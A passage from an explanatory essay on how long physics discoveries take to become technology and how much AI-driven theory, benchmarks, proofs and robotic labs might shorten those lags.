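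| van Raan | Neglected physics paper to patent | 13.7 years | About 33 years |

Delays were short in Hindsight and Mansfield, which had the shortest windows, and longest in TRACES, which had the longest window. But direct patent citations have a short average delay even though the data cover about 70 years, which suggests that applied research often reaches inventors within a decade.

### How early could inventions have been built?

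None of these studies separates idle time from the time an invention spent waiting for something it needed. Brian Potter tried to do this in his 2026 survey. He had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimate the earliest date people could have built each of 166 inventions and what had prevented them until then. The survey found that most inventions could not have come much earlier than they did.

Marginal Revolution cites the aeroplane as an invention that appeared fairly soon after it became possible. Powered flight needed an engine that was powerful for its weight, and none existed until about 1880, so the late 1880s were the earliest realistic date. The Wright brothers flew roughly 15 years later, in 1903.

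Inventors waited more often for technology, such as an engine, a material or a manufacturing method, than for science, such as a new law of nature. The histories of electric power and superconducting magnets fit this pattern.

The inventions that appeared longest after they became possible included the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete. Canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from punched cards, were also late. None of these inventions depended on recent discoveries in fundamental physics, which makes the laser's long delay look more unusual.

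Potter published his full prompt and Claude's answer for every invention, so readers can check each judgement. This matters because a small change in what counts as feasible can move a date by years. The laser's idle time, for example, ended in about 1950, when physicists began the work that led to the maser. It lasted about 22 years if a laser was already feasible in 1928, but only about 12 if a laser needed the mirrors and flash lamps of the late 1930s. Claude also learned about these inventions from histories written afterwards, when the right combination of parts was already obvious. If those histories overlook an obstacle, Claude probably will too. All 166 inventions were eventually built, so the list cannot show how many feasible inventions have yet to be built.

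### Are lags getting shorter?

Popular accounts often claim that new science now becomes technology much faster than it used to, and a science textbook's table of 18 innovations seems to support this. The eight ideas conceived before 1920 took 26 years on average to become products, and the ten conceived later took 13.

The averages depend heavily on the dates chosen for the table. It lists nuclear energy as taking 26 years, from 1919 to 1945, but counting from the publication of fission would give less than seven. It lists the video recorder as taking six years, from 1950 to 1956. Counting from Valdemar Poulsen's 1898 patent on magnetic sound recording would give 58.

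The choice of innovations matters just as much. The table includes roll-on deodorant and instant coffee, but not superconductivity, which took about 69 years to reach hospital scanners. It also excludes slow recent successes, because its last product dates from 1982. An idea conceived in 1960 could appear only if it became a product within 22 years.

That last problem is censoring, and a small example shows how large the bias can be. Imagine five discoveries made in the same year. Four become technology after 5, 10, 20 and 60 years, and the fifth never does. Someone who averages the completed lags after 25 years gets

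(5 + 10 + 20)/3 ≈ 12 years

and someone who does the same after 65 years gets

(5 + 10 + 20 + 60)/4 ≈ 24 years

The answer has doubled although the discoveries are the same. Recent discoveries will therefore look quicker than old ones even if nothing has changed.

The same problem affects the most direct evidence for shorter lags in physics. Van Raan found that the average time from a neglected paper to its first patent citation fell by about five years over 15 years of publications. In physics, it fell from 17.2 years for papers from 1980–82 to 13.0 for those from 1989–91. He warned that individual delays vary a lot. The newer papers also had less time to collect a late citation. Suppose the true delays were spread evenly between 0 and 30 years for papers from every year, and the records stopped in 2013. Papers from 1981 would have had time to show every delay, so their average would be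 15 years. Papers from 1993 could only show delays of up to 20 years, so their average would be 10. The average would appear to fall by five years even though the true delays had not changed.

The drop Mansfield found, from about seven years to six, is less vulnerable to this because he applied the same 15-year limit in both periods. But the drop is small, and it covers only university research that firms had already used. Potter's exercise also suggests shorter delays for recent inventions, but it measures the wait after an invention became feasible. That wait could shrink even if the full lag from discovery stayed the same.

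Two other studies found that the lag had grown. One of them, *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* (Perrons, Jaffe and Le, 2020), compared clean-energy patents with the papers they cite. The average delay rose from about five years to about eight after the 1980s. Clean technologies also depended more on science than fossil-fuel technologies did, so physics and chemistry matter a good deal in this field.

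Cao and colleagues examined about 70,000 patent citations to research on human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. The average delay between paper and patent was 10.5 years and was increasing. Inventors were still interested in the field, since patents cited about 20 percent of the papers from its four leading conferences, roughly twice the share for leading scientific journals and conferences in general.

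Looking back from patents can create the opposite bias. The main conference on human–computer interaction began in the early 1980s, so a patent from 1990 could not have cited one of its papers that was more than about eight years old, while a patent from 2015 could cite one that was over 30 years old. Some of the increase may just reflect the field getting older. This explanation is less convincing for clean energy research, which is a much older field.

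Together, these studies do not establish a general trend in lags, which may well have shortened in some industries and lengthened in others. Only van Raan's evidence is specific to fundamental physics, and censoring could explain it.

A better way to look for a trend is to take every discovery from a given period, including those that never became technology, and report what share had become technology after 10, 20 or 30 years. In the example of five discoveries, 60 percent had become technology within 20 years, and later applications would not change that figure. Such a count would include the W boson and the top quark, which studies that begin with successful products leave out. Nobody appears to have done this for all of physics, partly because it is hard to decide what counts as one discovery.

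Van Raan's sample comes closest, but his average of 13.7 years covers only the 62 physics papers that patents had cited. No patent had cited the other 327 by the time the records ended, when those papers were about 19 to 33 years old. A typical neglected physics paper had therefore already waited longer than 13.7 years for a patent to cite it, and may never be cited by one.

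## What is claimed for AI in physics, and what AI has done there so far

The lags in those studies come from research that people did. Several people who build or study AI expect it to do such research much faster, but they don't all expect the same kind of breakthrough. A "breakthrough in physics" can mean a new law of nature, a new result derived from known laws, or a new device.

### What proponents expect

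The company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) makes the strongest claim about physics itself. One of its founders makes the case in *Physical Superintelligence*, a post in the newsletter The Innermost Loop that discloses the writer's financial interest in PSI. The founder argues that countless discoveries across the physical sciences are "bottlenecked on breakthroughs in physics" that no single human mind could reach. PSI wants to build one AI system that reasons like a theorist, checks its ideas by computation, tests them by experiment and takes them to market. The post names transistors, nuclear energy and lasers as products of the last golden age of physics, though the transistor was held up largely by a lack of pure crystals, and the laser by the fact that nobody had yet combined known ideas.

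In a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR imagines a vast population of AI agents that are better than people at research, including research on AI. A year or two into their work, Cotra expects "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". Molecular nanotechnology means machines that build things by placing individual molecules. As far as anyone knows, neither technology needs a new law of physics, so this is mainly a forecast about engineering. Epoch AI replies that hardly anyone has worked out how hard such technologies would be to develop.

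Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* goes into more detail about what could slow AI down. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He doubts that even this would transform the world in days. A science may gain little from more intelligence if it is short of something else, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

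Amodei lists several such limits. Hardware takes time to build, and experiments often have to follow one another, so a large project may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. Even a very powerful AI could predict some chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. Legal rules and habits slow adoption, and the laws of physics can't be broken. Data can also be scarce, as in particle physics, where theorists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

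Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. His boldest scientific forecasts are for biology, where he thinks the most important discoveries could come at least ten times faster, partly because people could have made many of them years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. That delay resembles the laser's idle time. Physics is not among the five areas the essay covers in detail.

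Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both used physics as a test of machine intelligence. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes a conversation with the physicist David Deutsch in which Altman imagined that a future model "figured out quantum gravity" and could explain how it did so and why it chose the problem. Physicists have spent decades looking for a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. Altman offered this as a sign of general intelligence, not as a firm forecast.

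Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test". As Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* describes it, developers would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Dubach's *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* reports that Hassabis also predicted a "new golden era of discovery" within 10 to 15 years in an interview with Fortune.

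Alex Lupsasca, a physicist who joined OpenAI, has a more modest aim. OpenAI Academy describes it as working out the consequences of physics insights faster, so that researchers spend less time stuck.

These hopes amount to three separate claims:

- AI will find new laws, as Maxwell did when he added a new effect to the theory of electromagnetism. Altman's and Hassabis's tests both concern this.
- AI will work out the consequences of known laws, as Frisch and Peierls did for a lump of uranium-235. This is Lupsasca's aim.
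- AI will design working devices, as Cotra expects.

PSI hopes to do all of them. Success at one would be only weak evidence that it could do the others, and the time it takes for a technology to follow can vary widely. Radio came 34 years after Maxwell's theory, and the atomic bomb came five years after Frisch and Peierls's calculation.

### Fifty unpublished problems

The second claim is the easiest to test. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 problems whose answers physicists had worked out but not published. Some came from old research notes. More often, a physicist changed a calculation from a recent paper enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. Each problem would typically take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring specialty considerably longer.

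In one problem, a fluid flows over a flat plate, and the solver has to find the width of the first strong streaks that appear just above the surface. The expected method is to simulate the flow in three dimensions, extract the velocities at the right height and measure the streaks. Other problems involve black holes, magnets or particle scattering, and the team doubts that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set.

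The team tested five AI agents, meaning language models with tools for running programs and searching the web. The agents received each problem without hints and usually had eight hours to solve it on a small virtual computer. The answers were numbers, so nobody had to judge an argument to mark them. The team ran the full set once with web search and once without.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost per problem with search, at list prices |
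|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

Astra at first seemed to score nearly 90 percent, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). When the team gave Astra the official solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it replied that the mistakes were in the official solutions. The physicists checked, found subtle errors in their own work and corrected them.

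The scores barely changed without web search, which suggests that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, so a few answers may have leaked into training data. A more important limitation is that these were "turn-the-crank" problems, the team's term for problems that extend a known result using known methods. The team had advised contributors to publish anything important instead.

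No agent solved the one problem that Astra missed. The agents were given a curve and had to find an equation that would produce it, whereas in most of the other problems they were given the physics and had to find the result. The team kept the problem because researchers sometimes have imprecise data and must find the physics behind it. Finding a new law is more like this problem than like the other 49. But the problem also involved some wordplay, so the failure is weak evidence that AI cannot find laws.

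AI does much worse when it has to carry out a whole research project. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), 42 physicists wrote 56 tasks based on their own research in theory, computation and experiment. An agent has to review the literature, plan and do the research, and write a paper, and the result must be correct and good enough to publish. The best of the 26 set-ups tested passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27 percent. The best agents were weak mainly in rigour and expert intuition, and less so in knowledge of physics.

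### A formula for gluons

AI has also solved problems that physicists were stuck on. Lupsasca and several colleagues had spent about a year looking for a general formula for one way gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, scatter off one another. They could do the calculation by hand only for small numbers of gluons. According to SuperDataScience's podcast page *SDS 980*, GPT-5.2 Pro reduced an expression with 32 variables to a single line, then within minutes proposed a formula for any number of gluons. A more powerful internal OpenAI model proved the formula in about 12 hours, and the team posted the result in February 2026.

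The usual method adds up Feynman diagrams, each representing one way the particles could interact. The Quantum Insider's *AI Scientist Spots What Physicists Missed in Gluon Scattering* explains that the resulting expressions grow faster than exponentially as the number of gluons rises. The new formula replaces these expressions with a short product of simple values for one special arrangement of the particles' motion. The formula follows from the accepted theory of gluons, so it shortens a calculation without adding a new force or particle.

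### Proving that a theory exists

The accepted theory of gluons is a Yang–Mills theory, a type of theory that Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills introduced in 1954. Theories of this type describe every known force except gravity. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists.

Proving that Yang-Mills theory "exists" means stating the exact theory, with no approximations, and proving that its axioms make sense. As 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains, nobody had done this, and few had tried, because the problem seemed very hard and not especially urgent. Physicists use approximations and simulations that work well in practice. For example, they can replace space and time with a grid of points, calculate on the grid, and then repeat the calculation on a finer one.

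A computer had checked the steps of OpenAI's proof, but people still had to decide whether it proved the right theorem. David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on Yang–Mills theory, chaired a committee of five to do this. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They set stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on.

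The proof predicts no new effect. Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, notes that accelerator experiments had already confirmed the theory's predictions. Physicists also knew how to calculate that most of the mass of ordinary matter comes from the motion and interaction of the particles inside protons and neutrons. They lacked a proof that the mathematics behind these calculations is sound. Proving that the theory exists is also only the first step in a million-dollar prize problem. The second step, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open in late November.

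OpenAI's other results may matter more for physics. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP), connects the work to the full theory of quarks and gluons and to completions of the Standard Model. On 25 November the committee released all its remaining material from OpenAI, but had not yet assessed it.

### A limit on quantum computers

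PSI's main result so far is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which it announced in November 2026. The conjecture implies a limit on how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) measures a computer's speed by how many times it must look at its input, a long string of 0s and 1s. Shor's factoring algorithm needs exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary computer because its input contains a repeating pattern, which a random string almost never has. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could still need exponentially fewer looks to answer a yes-or-no question about a random string.

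After T looks, the quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one if it can estimate this polynomial after reading only a few bits. PSI gives an example with four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is only 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which happens half the time, so its influence is

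½ × 0.2² = 0.02

and x₂ has the same influence. An ordinary computer should therefore read x₄ first. If x₄ is 1, f lies between 0.6 and 0.9, and if x₄ is 0, f lies between 0.1 and 0.4. One look is enough to tell whether the quantum computer would probably answer yes.

According to the conjecture, every polynomial of this kind that varies noticeably has at least one fairly influential bit, however long the string. PSI's system proved that the largest influence is at least about 1/d⁶, where d is the degree. An ordinary computer can therefore keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the rest hardly matter, and for most strings the number of bits it must read grows only as a fixed power of T.

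The system used a non-public Anthropic model and produced a complete proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Four Stanford researchers who had proved a special case in August called it "a huge result".

The theorem rules out something that most experts already thought impossible. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that it does not affect Shor's algorithm, the simulation of physics and chemistry, or how engineers build quantum computers. He complains that a computer scientist nevertheless told 137,000 followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". The theorem's main practical value is probably to save researchers from looking for speedups that cannot exist.

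### Experiment as the judge

Physicists have taken up AI quickly. Kagan-Kans reports that Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers, and that Juan Maldacena uses OpenAI's models for calculations and literature searches. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty solutions for the 50-problem test, now uses Astra to check about one of his old papers a day, and it nearly always flags something. OpenAI gives Karch a free subscription. Another physicist posted that Claude had taken 10 hours to reproduce the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculations.

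Mathematicians can rely on a proof once a computer has checked it, but physics, as Kagan-Kans puts it, is "bound to the real world through experiment". A proposed law of nature can be mathematically flawless and still be wrong, so somebody has to test it. Hertz's spark experiments confirmed Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism more than twenty years after Maxwell proposed it.

Quantum gravity would be especially hard to test. Physicists expect its effects to become strong at around 10¹⁹ GeV, roughly a million billion times the collision energy of the largest accelerator. An AI could produce several consistent theories that physicists have no direct way to choose between, although it might also think of an indirect test that people have missed. Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, objects to treating each AI proof in mathematics as a sign that AI will solve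 quantum gravity next.

AI is also starting to help with experiments. Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026) describes a plan to use AI to tune magnets and other equipment at Mu2e, a Fermilab experiment that looks for muons turning into electrons, which would be a new effect. Even with AI's help, the experiment still has to make the muons and detect the electrons.

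Chandra and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that autonomous agents had "not achieved a notable breakthrough" in theoretical physics. They partly attribute this to calculation coming late in research, after somebody has constructed a theory, asked a good question about it, and turned the question into a problem with a definite answer. In their experience, agents asked to propose new problems dwell on details that people find dull, and agents that get stuck are bad at switching to an easier, equally interesting problem. They could not measure this, and they accept that other physicists' experiences may differ.

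These weaknesses may not last. About six months before Kagan-Kans's article, Suvrat Raju, one of the test's coordinators, gave a leading model one unpublished problem, which it got wrong. By September, leading models could solve about 60 percent of the problems, and a few weeks later Astra solved 98 percent of the final set.

### Which claims the results support

The results so far strongly support the claim that AI can work out consequences of known laws, at least when the question is well defined. None of them proposes a new law of nature, so they provide little support for the hopes of Altman and Hassabis. None of them is a device, either. PSI's theorem comes closest to engineering, because it limits what a future machine can do, but it is a result in pure mathematics. It shows that PSI's system can solve a famous problem, but not that the lack of a solution was holding back other sciences.

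| Result, 2026 | What it established | New physical effect? | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gluon formula | A shorter way to calculate one kind of scattering | No | Consequences of known laws |
| TheoPhysEval | AI can do specialist calculations for a few dollars each | No | Consequences of known laws |
| Yang–Mills proof | An accepted theory has an exact mathematical form | No | Consequences of known laws |
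| Aaronson–Ambainis proof | Quantum computers have no exponential advantage on most random yes-or-no problems | No | Consequences of known laws, with a limit on future devices |
| FrontierPhysics | AI completes at most about a quarter of attempts at whole projects | No | Consequences of known laws, but only weakly |

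## Which parts of the lag AI could shorten

AI can now do in hours some calculations that used to take physicists months. How much this shortens a technology's lag depends on how much of the lag was spent on theory, because faster theory doesn't directly reduce the years engineers spend purifying a crystal or building a factory.

### A formula for the time saved

Suppose theory takes up a fraction p of the lag, and AI makes theory s times faster. The rest of the lag, 1 − p, takes as long as before, so the whole becomes

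1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. If theory is a fifth of the lag and AI does it 100 times faster, the result is

1 / (0.8 + 0.2/100) ≈ 1.25

and a 30-year lag shrinks to about 24 years. An infinitely fast theorist would barely do better, because 1/0.8 is also 1.25.

Computer designers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* applies it to whole fields of research. Perhaps 90 percent of the work in pure mathematics is thinking and routine calculation, which limits the speed-up to tenfold. In commercial aviation the share may be 30 percent, which limits the speed-up to about 1.4 times, because companies still have to build prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace their fleets. These percentages are guesses, and historical cases with dated stages give slightly firmer ones.

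Radio had an unusually large p. Of its 34-year lag, 23 years passed before anyone published a convincing observation of radio waves, largely because the theory was difficult. Counting all 23 years as theory makes p about 0.68, which is an overestimate because Hertz also had to build and adjust his apparatus.

For the transistor, p was much smaller. The Bell Labs group took two years, from the start of 1946 to January 1948, to get from Shockley's first calculations to the junction design. Even if all of that time counts as theory, it is about a tenth of the 21 years between Wilson's band theory and the first transistor hearing aids.

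| Case | Whole lag | Time on theory | Speed-up if theory is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, 1865–1899 | 34 years | Up to 23 years | 3.0 |
| Transistor, 1931–1952 | 21 years | About 2 years | 1.1 |
| First laser, 1916–1960 | 44 years | About 12 years | 1.4 |

### Where the formula misleads

The formula assumes that stages follow one another, but they often overlap. Physicists had no satisfactory theory of crystal rectifiers until 1938, seven years after Wilson's paper, but in 1935 nobody had germanium pure enough to make use of a better theory. Adding those seven years to the transistor's theory time would therefore give a misleadingly high speed-up of 1.7.

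Idle time makes the formula err in the other direction, understating the speed-up. The formula leaves the laser's idle years untouched because nobody was doing theory in them, but an AI that noticed the missing combination of ideas would have removed them too. Removing the 22 idle years as well as the 12 years of theory leaves about ten, a speed-up of more than four. But if a laser needed the mirrors and flash lamps of the late 1930s, those ten years of work could not have started before about 1938. The first laser would then have arrived in about 1948, which brings the speed-up back to 1.4.

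Theory can also shrink the other stages. For example, theorists cut the estimated size of a code-breaking quantum computer a thousandfold, which reduced the number of qubits that engineers have to build. A fixed p can describe theorists finishing their own stage early, but not this reduction in the engineers' work.

### What scientists report so far

Scientists still report only modest time savings from AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, which would make a 40-hour week's work about 1.2 times as fast. They mostly spent the saved time on more research.

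Much of that research now has to wait for a laboratory. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that about 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41 percent and shrunk for about 25 percent. Of those who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may overrepresent heavy users of AI.

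Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) reaches a larger figure by a different method. Its researchers analysed 207,000 research sessions and estimated how much of a new project AI could do if scientists fully used its present abilities. The estimate was 27 to 52 percent of the hours, with a median of 38 percent, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026). If those hours were removed entirely, the formula gives speed-ups of 1.4 to 2.1 times.

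Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the gain is about twofold in statistics and computer science, and that laboratory work limits it in biology and chemistry. Anthropic's upper figure, a 16-fold increase in scientific output, requires AI to automate every research task. These figures apply to research, which is only the first part of most lags.

### Ideas that nobody has combined

Idle time is where AI could save the most for the least money, because it can read the journals of many fields cheaply.

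In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes working with Anthropic's Claude to build a set of tools for exact calculations. The same calculations appear in very different subjects, and Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections were often correct but unremarkable until experts in those fields steered the work towards questions they cared about. Townes could both notice that two fields share some mathematics and judge whether anybody needs the result; on this evidence, AI is already good at the first and worse at the second.

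AI may steer researchers away from neglected ideas. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found the pattern its title describes. The scientists in the Google and MIT survey reported more insights from other fields, but also a shift towards safer questions. An AI that mostly suggests popular topics would probably miss an idea as obscure as Fabrikant's. A deliberate search of the old literature should do better and would be cheap to run.

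The total saving may still be small, since Potter's survey suggests that few inventions have a gap like the laser's to close.

### New materials

Materials research uses more AI and more robots than any other part of the lag, and its results at the prediction stage are impressive. *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (赵, 2026) reports that a Chinese AI agent called ElementsClaw screened 2.4 million crystal structures in the equivalent of 28 hours of computing on a single AI chip. It identified 68,000 possible superconductors, while the main international database lists about 2,000 after decades of work.

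The team has made and confirmed four of the 68,000. The best of them superconducts below 6.5 degrees above absolute zero, a limit not much higher than that of mercury in 1911 and far lower than the yttrium ceramic's 93 degrees. But screening could have helped in at least one earlier case. A system that searched the known superconductors for ones worth testing in a strong field might have saved most of the six years that niobium–tin went untested.

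Predicting that a crystal would be stable is easier than finding a way to make it. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests whether AI models can find new electrical insulators that conduct heat well. Chip makers want these materials so that they can stack memory on processors without overheating them. All seven models tested found new materials by computation, and the best averaged four per run, but only one of all the candidates had a plausible route to making it. The test did not include the latest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, so the result may already be out of date.

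Robots can take over some of the work of making materials. The A-Lab at Berkeley mixes powders, heats them and identifies the products with X-rays, with AI choosing the recipes. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the corrected result of the lab's best-known campaign as 36 compounds from 57 targets in 17 days, with four compounds still inconclusive. At that pace, trying all 68,000 candidates would take one such laboratory about 56 years, or 56 laboratories about a year.

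Adding laboratories, however, does not make any single test faster. In a more recent A-Lab campaign on battery materials, described in *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (2026), robots weigh and mix the powders, dry the slurry at 80°C, load it into a furnace, recover the solid and X-ray it. The lab processes samples in parallel, but each one goes through these steps in order. If a problem takes 30 two-day rounds of experiments, and each round depends on the last, it takes 60 days however many furnaces the laboratory has. AI can shorten this only by choosing better experiments, so that fewer rounds are needed.

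Robots can still do only a narrow range of experiments. Earlier robotic laboratories for making solids worked in ordinary air, which ruled out many battery materials because air destroys them. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a version inside a sealed glovebox, though people still help with some measurements. James Zou, who builds virtual laboratories at Stanford, told Scientific American that automation mostly covers some chemistry experiments and that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

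AI may reduce the work of setting up new robotic experiments. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues at the University of Toronto had AI agents develop the robot skills that a new experiment required, first in simulation and then with real equipment. The agents then ran an experiment with 19 robotic stages on quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, in 96 small wells. People set the goals and approved the plans. The experiment included eight hours at 60°C, which planning could not have shortened.

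Finding the compound is often the quick part of making a device. Most of the lag for yttrium tape came after physicists had the ceramic. The AI result most relevant to that kind of delay is probably from Rainbow, a laboratory with four robotic modules. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, it made 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals, tuned them to six target colours and then scaled up the production method 30-fold from a laboratory batch, which is still far below factory scale. Tape makers adjusted their deposition machines in much the same way, by changing a setting and measuring the product, but far more slowly.

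### Slow test machines

AI can help less when each experiment needs a new machine, as is often the case in fusion research. It could plausibly improve the designs, find faults earlier and choose better settings for each run, but governments would still have had to pay for JET's successor.

Simulation is the main hope for skipping a machine altogether. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that run complex materials simulations from start to finish, so scientists without special training can use them. Duraisamy mentions a bigger success, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein in seconds, when working out just one used to take an entire doctoral thesis. In effect, this moved the experiment from the slow part of the lag to the fast part and raised p.

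AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures, which Duraisamy estimates took about 100,000 years of doctoral students' work. AI weather forecasts likewise depended on 50 years of simulations and sensor readings. Fusion researchers have decades of data on how plasma behaves in tokamaks, so AI might predict the next plasma fairly well, but they have no data on a reactor wall after years of full neutron exposure. A simulation could calculate the damage from known physics, but somebody would have to check the result before a utility relied on it for a power station.

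### Complementary industries and missing customers

Some technologies are delayed until another industry supplies something they need, as electric power needed lamps and optical fibre needed small lasers. AI can help shorten this kind of delay when it also speeds up the other industry. Solar farm construction is a possible example. MIT's *Making solar projects cheaper and faster* describes portable factories, made by a company called Charge, in which robots assemble parts of a solar farm on site. A prototype has built one solar farm, and the company has raised $22 million for its first commercial deployments. This is evidence that robots can do the work, but it doesn't yet show that they have sped up the industry.

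Delays caused by a lack of customers, such as the wait before hospitals created demand for superconducting magnets, are harder for AI to shorten. AI can suggest uses, but somebody still has to want one enough to pay for it.

The AI industry is becoming such a customer. Its chips and data centres need better heat-conducting insulators. According to the Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026), a company that grew out of the consortium's Toronto laboratories finds new cooling fluids for data centres about 100 times faster than conventional methods. This is the consortium's own figure, and it excludes the time needed to bring a fluid to market. Still, urgent demand can shorten a lag by years, as demand from radar did for germanium. Demand from AI companies will mainly help the technologies they need, and it seems unlikely to help muon-catalysed fusion.

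### When the product is software

Some discoveries require building almost nothing. A new algorithm, for example, can run on existing computers as soon as someone programs it, so theory makes up nearly the whole lag and p is close to 1.

Cryptography provided an example in December 2026, when the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that, while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and told the US government first. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record. Neither the companies nor the agency saw an immediate threat to the public. Bloomingbit, citing the Financial Times, reports that the findings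 do not break RSA-2048.

Physicists and engineers have spent 32 years trying to build the quantum computer that Shor's algorithm needs. A purely mathematical attack could avoid that wait. How soon anyone could exploit these weaknesses depends on how much computing that takes, which the companies have not revealed.

Defence is slower than attack here because an attacker needs one working program, while defenders have to replace the old method everywhere. Newer standards unaffected by the findings already exist, but Anthropic and OpenAI expect their own switch to last into the first half of 2027.

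Faster matrix multiplication looks like the same kind of result. It matters because AI models and physics simulations spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), Andreas Maier describes OpenAI's proof that the best possible method takes about n^2.25 steps when n is very large. The best exponent known before was about 2.37.

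The catch is in the words "very large". The actual number of steps is

C × n^2.25

where C is a constant that the exponent leaves out. Setting this equal to n³ shows that the new method wins only when n is larger than C^(4/3). For tables with 10,000 rows, it wins if C is below 1,000. If C were a million, it would win only above 100 million rows, and each table would then hold 10 million billion numbers, far more than any AI chip can store.

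Nobody uses the earlier record-setting methods because their constants are too large. Programmers who want something faster than the schoolbook method usually choose Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which has an exponent of about 2.81. OpenAI's theorem settles the exponent but not the constant C, so it doesn't by itself guarantee any saving at the sizes people use. Data movement may also matter more than arithmetic. Discovered Materials notes that AI chips lose most of their energy moving data between memory and processor, and a method with fewer multiplications can easily require more data movement.

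A result can consist entirely of software and still have no practical use. The cryptographic findings matter because they concern systems people already depend on, at the sizes used in practice.

### Solar power that doubles in weeks

The strongest case for speed is that AI would also shorten the physical part of the lag, which is most of it. Simulations would replace many experiments, thousands of laboratories would work in parallel, and robots would build the laboratories and factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots run factories that build more robots, and finally very small machines do the building. It forecasts that the first stage will multiply physical output tenfold within a few years, and that robot factories will copy themselves about once a year.

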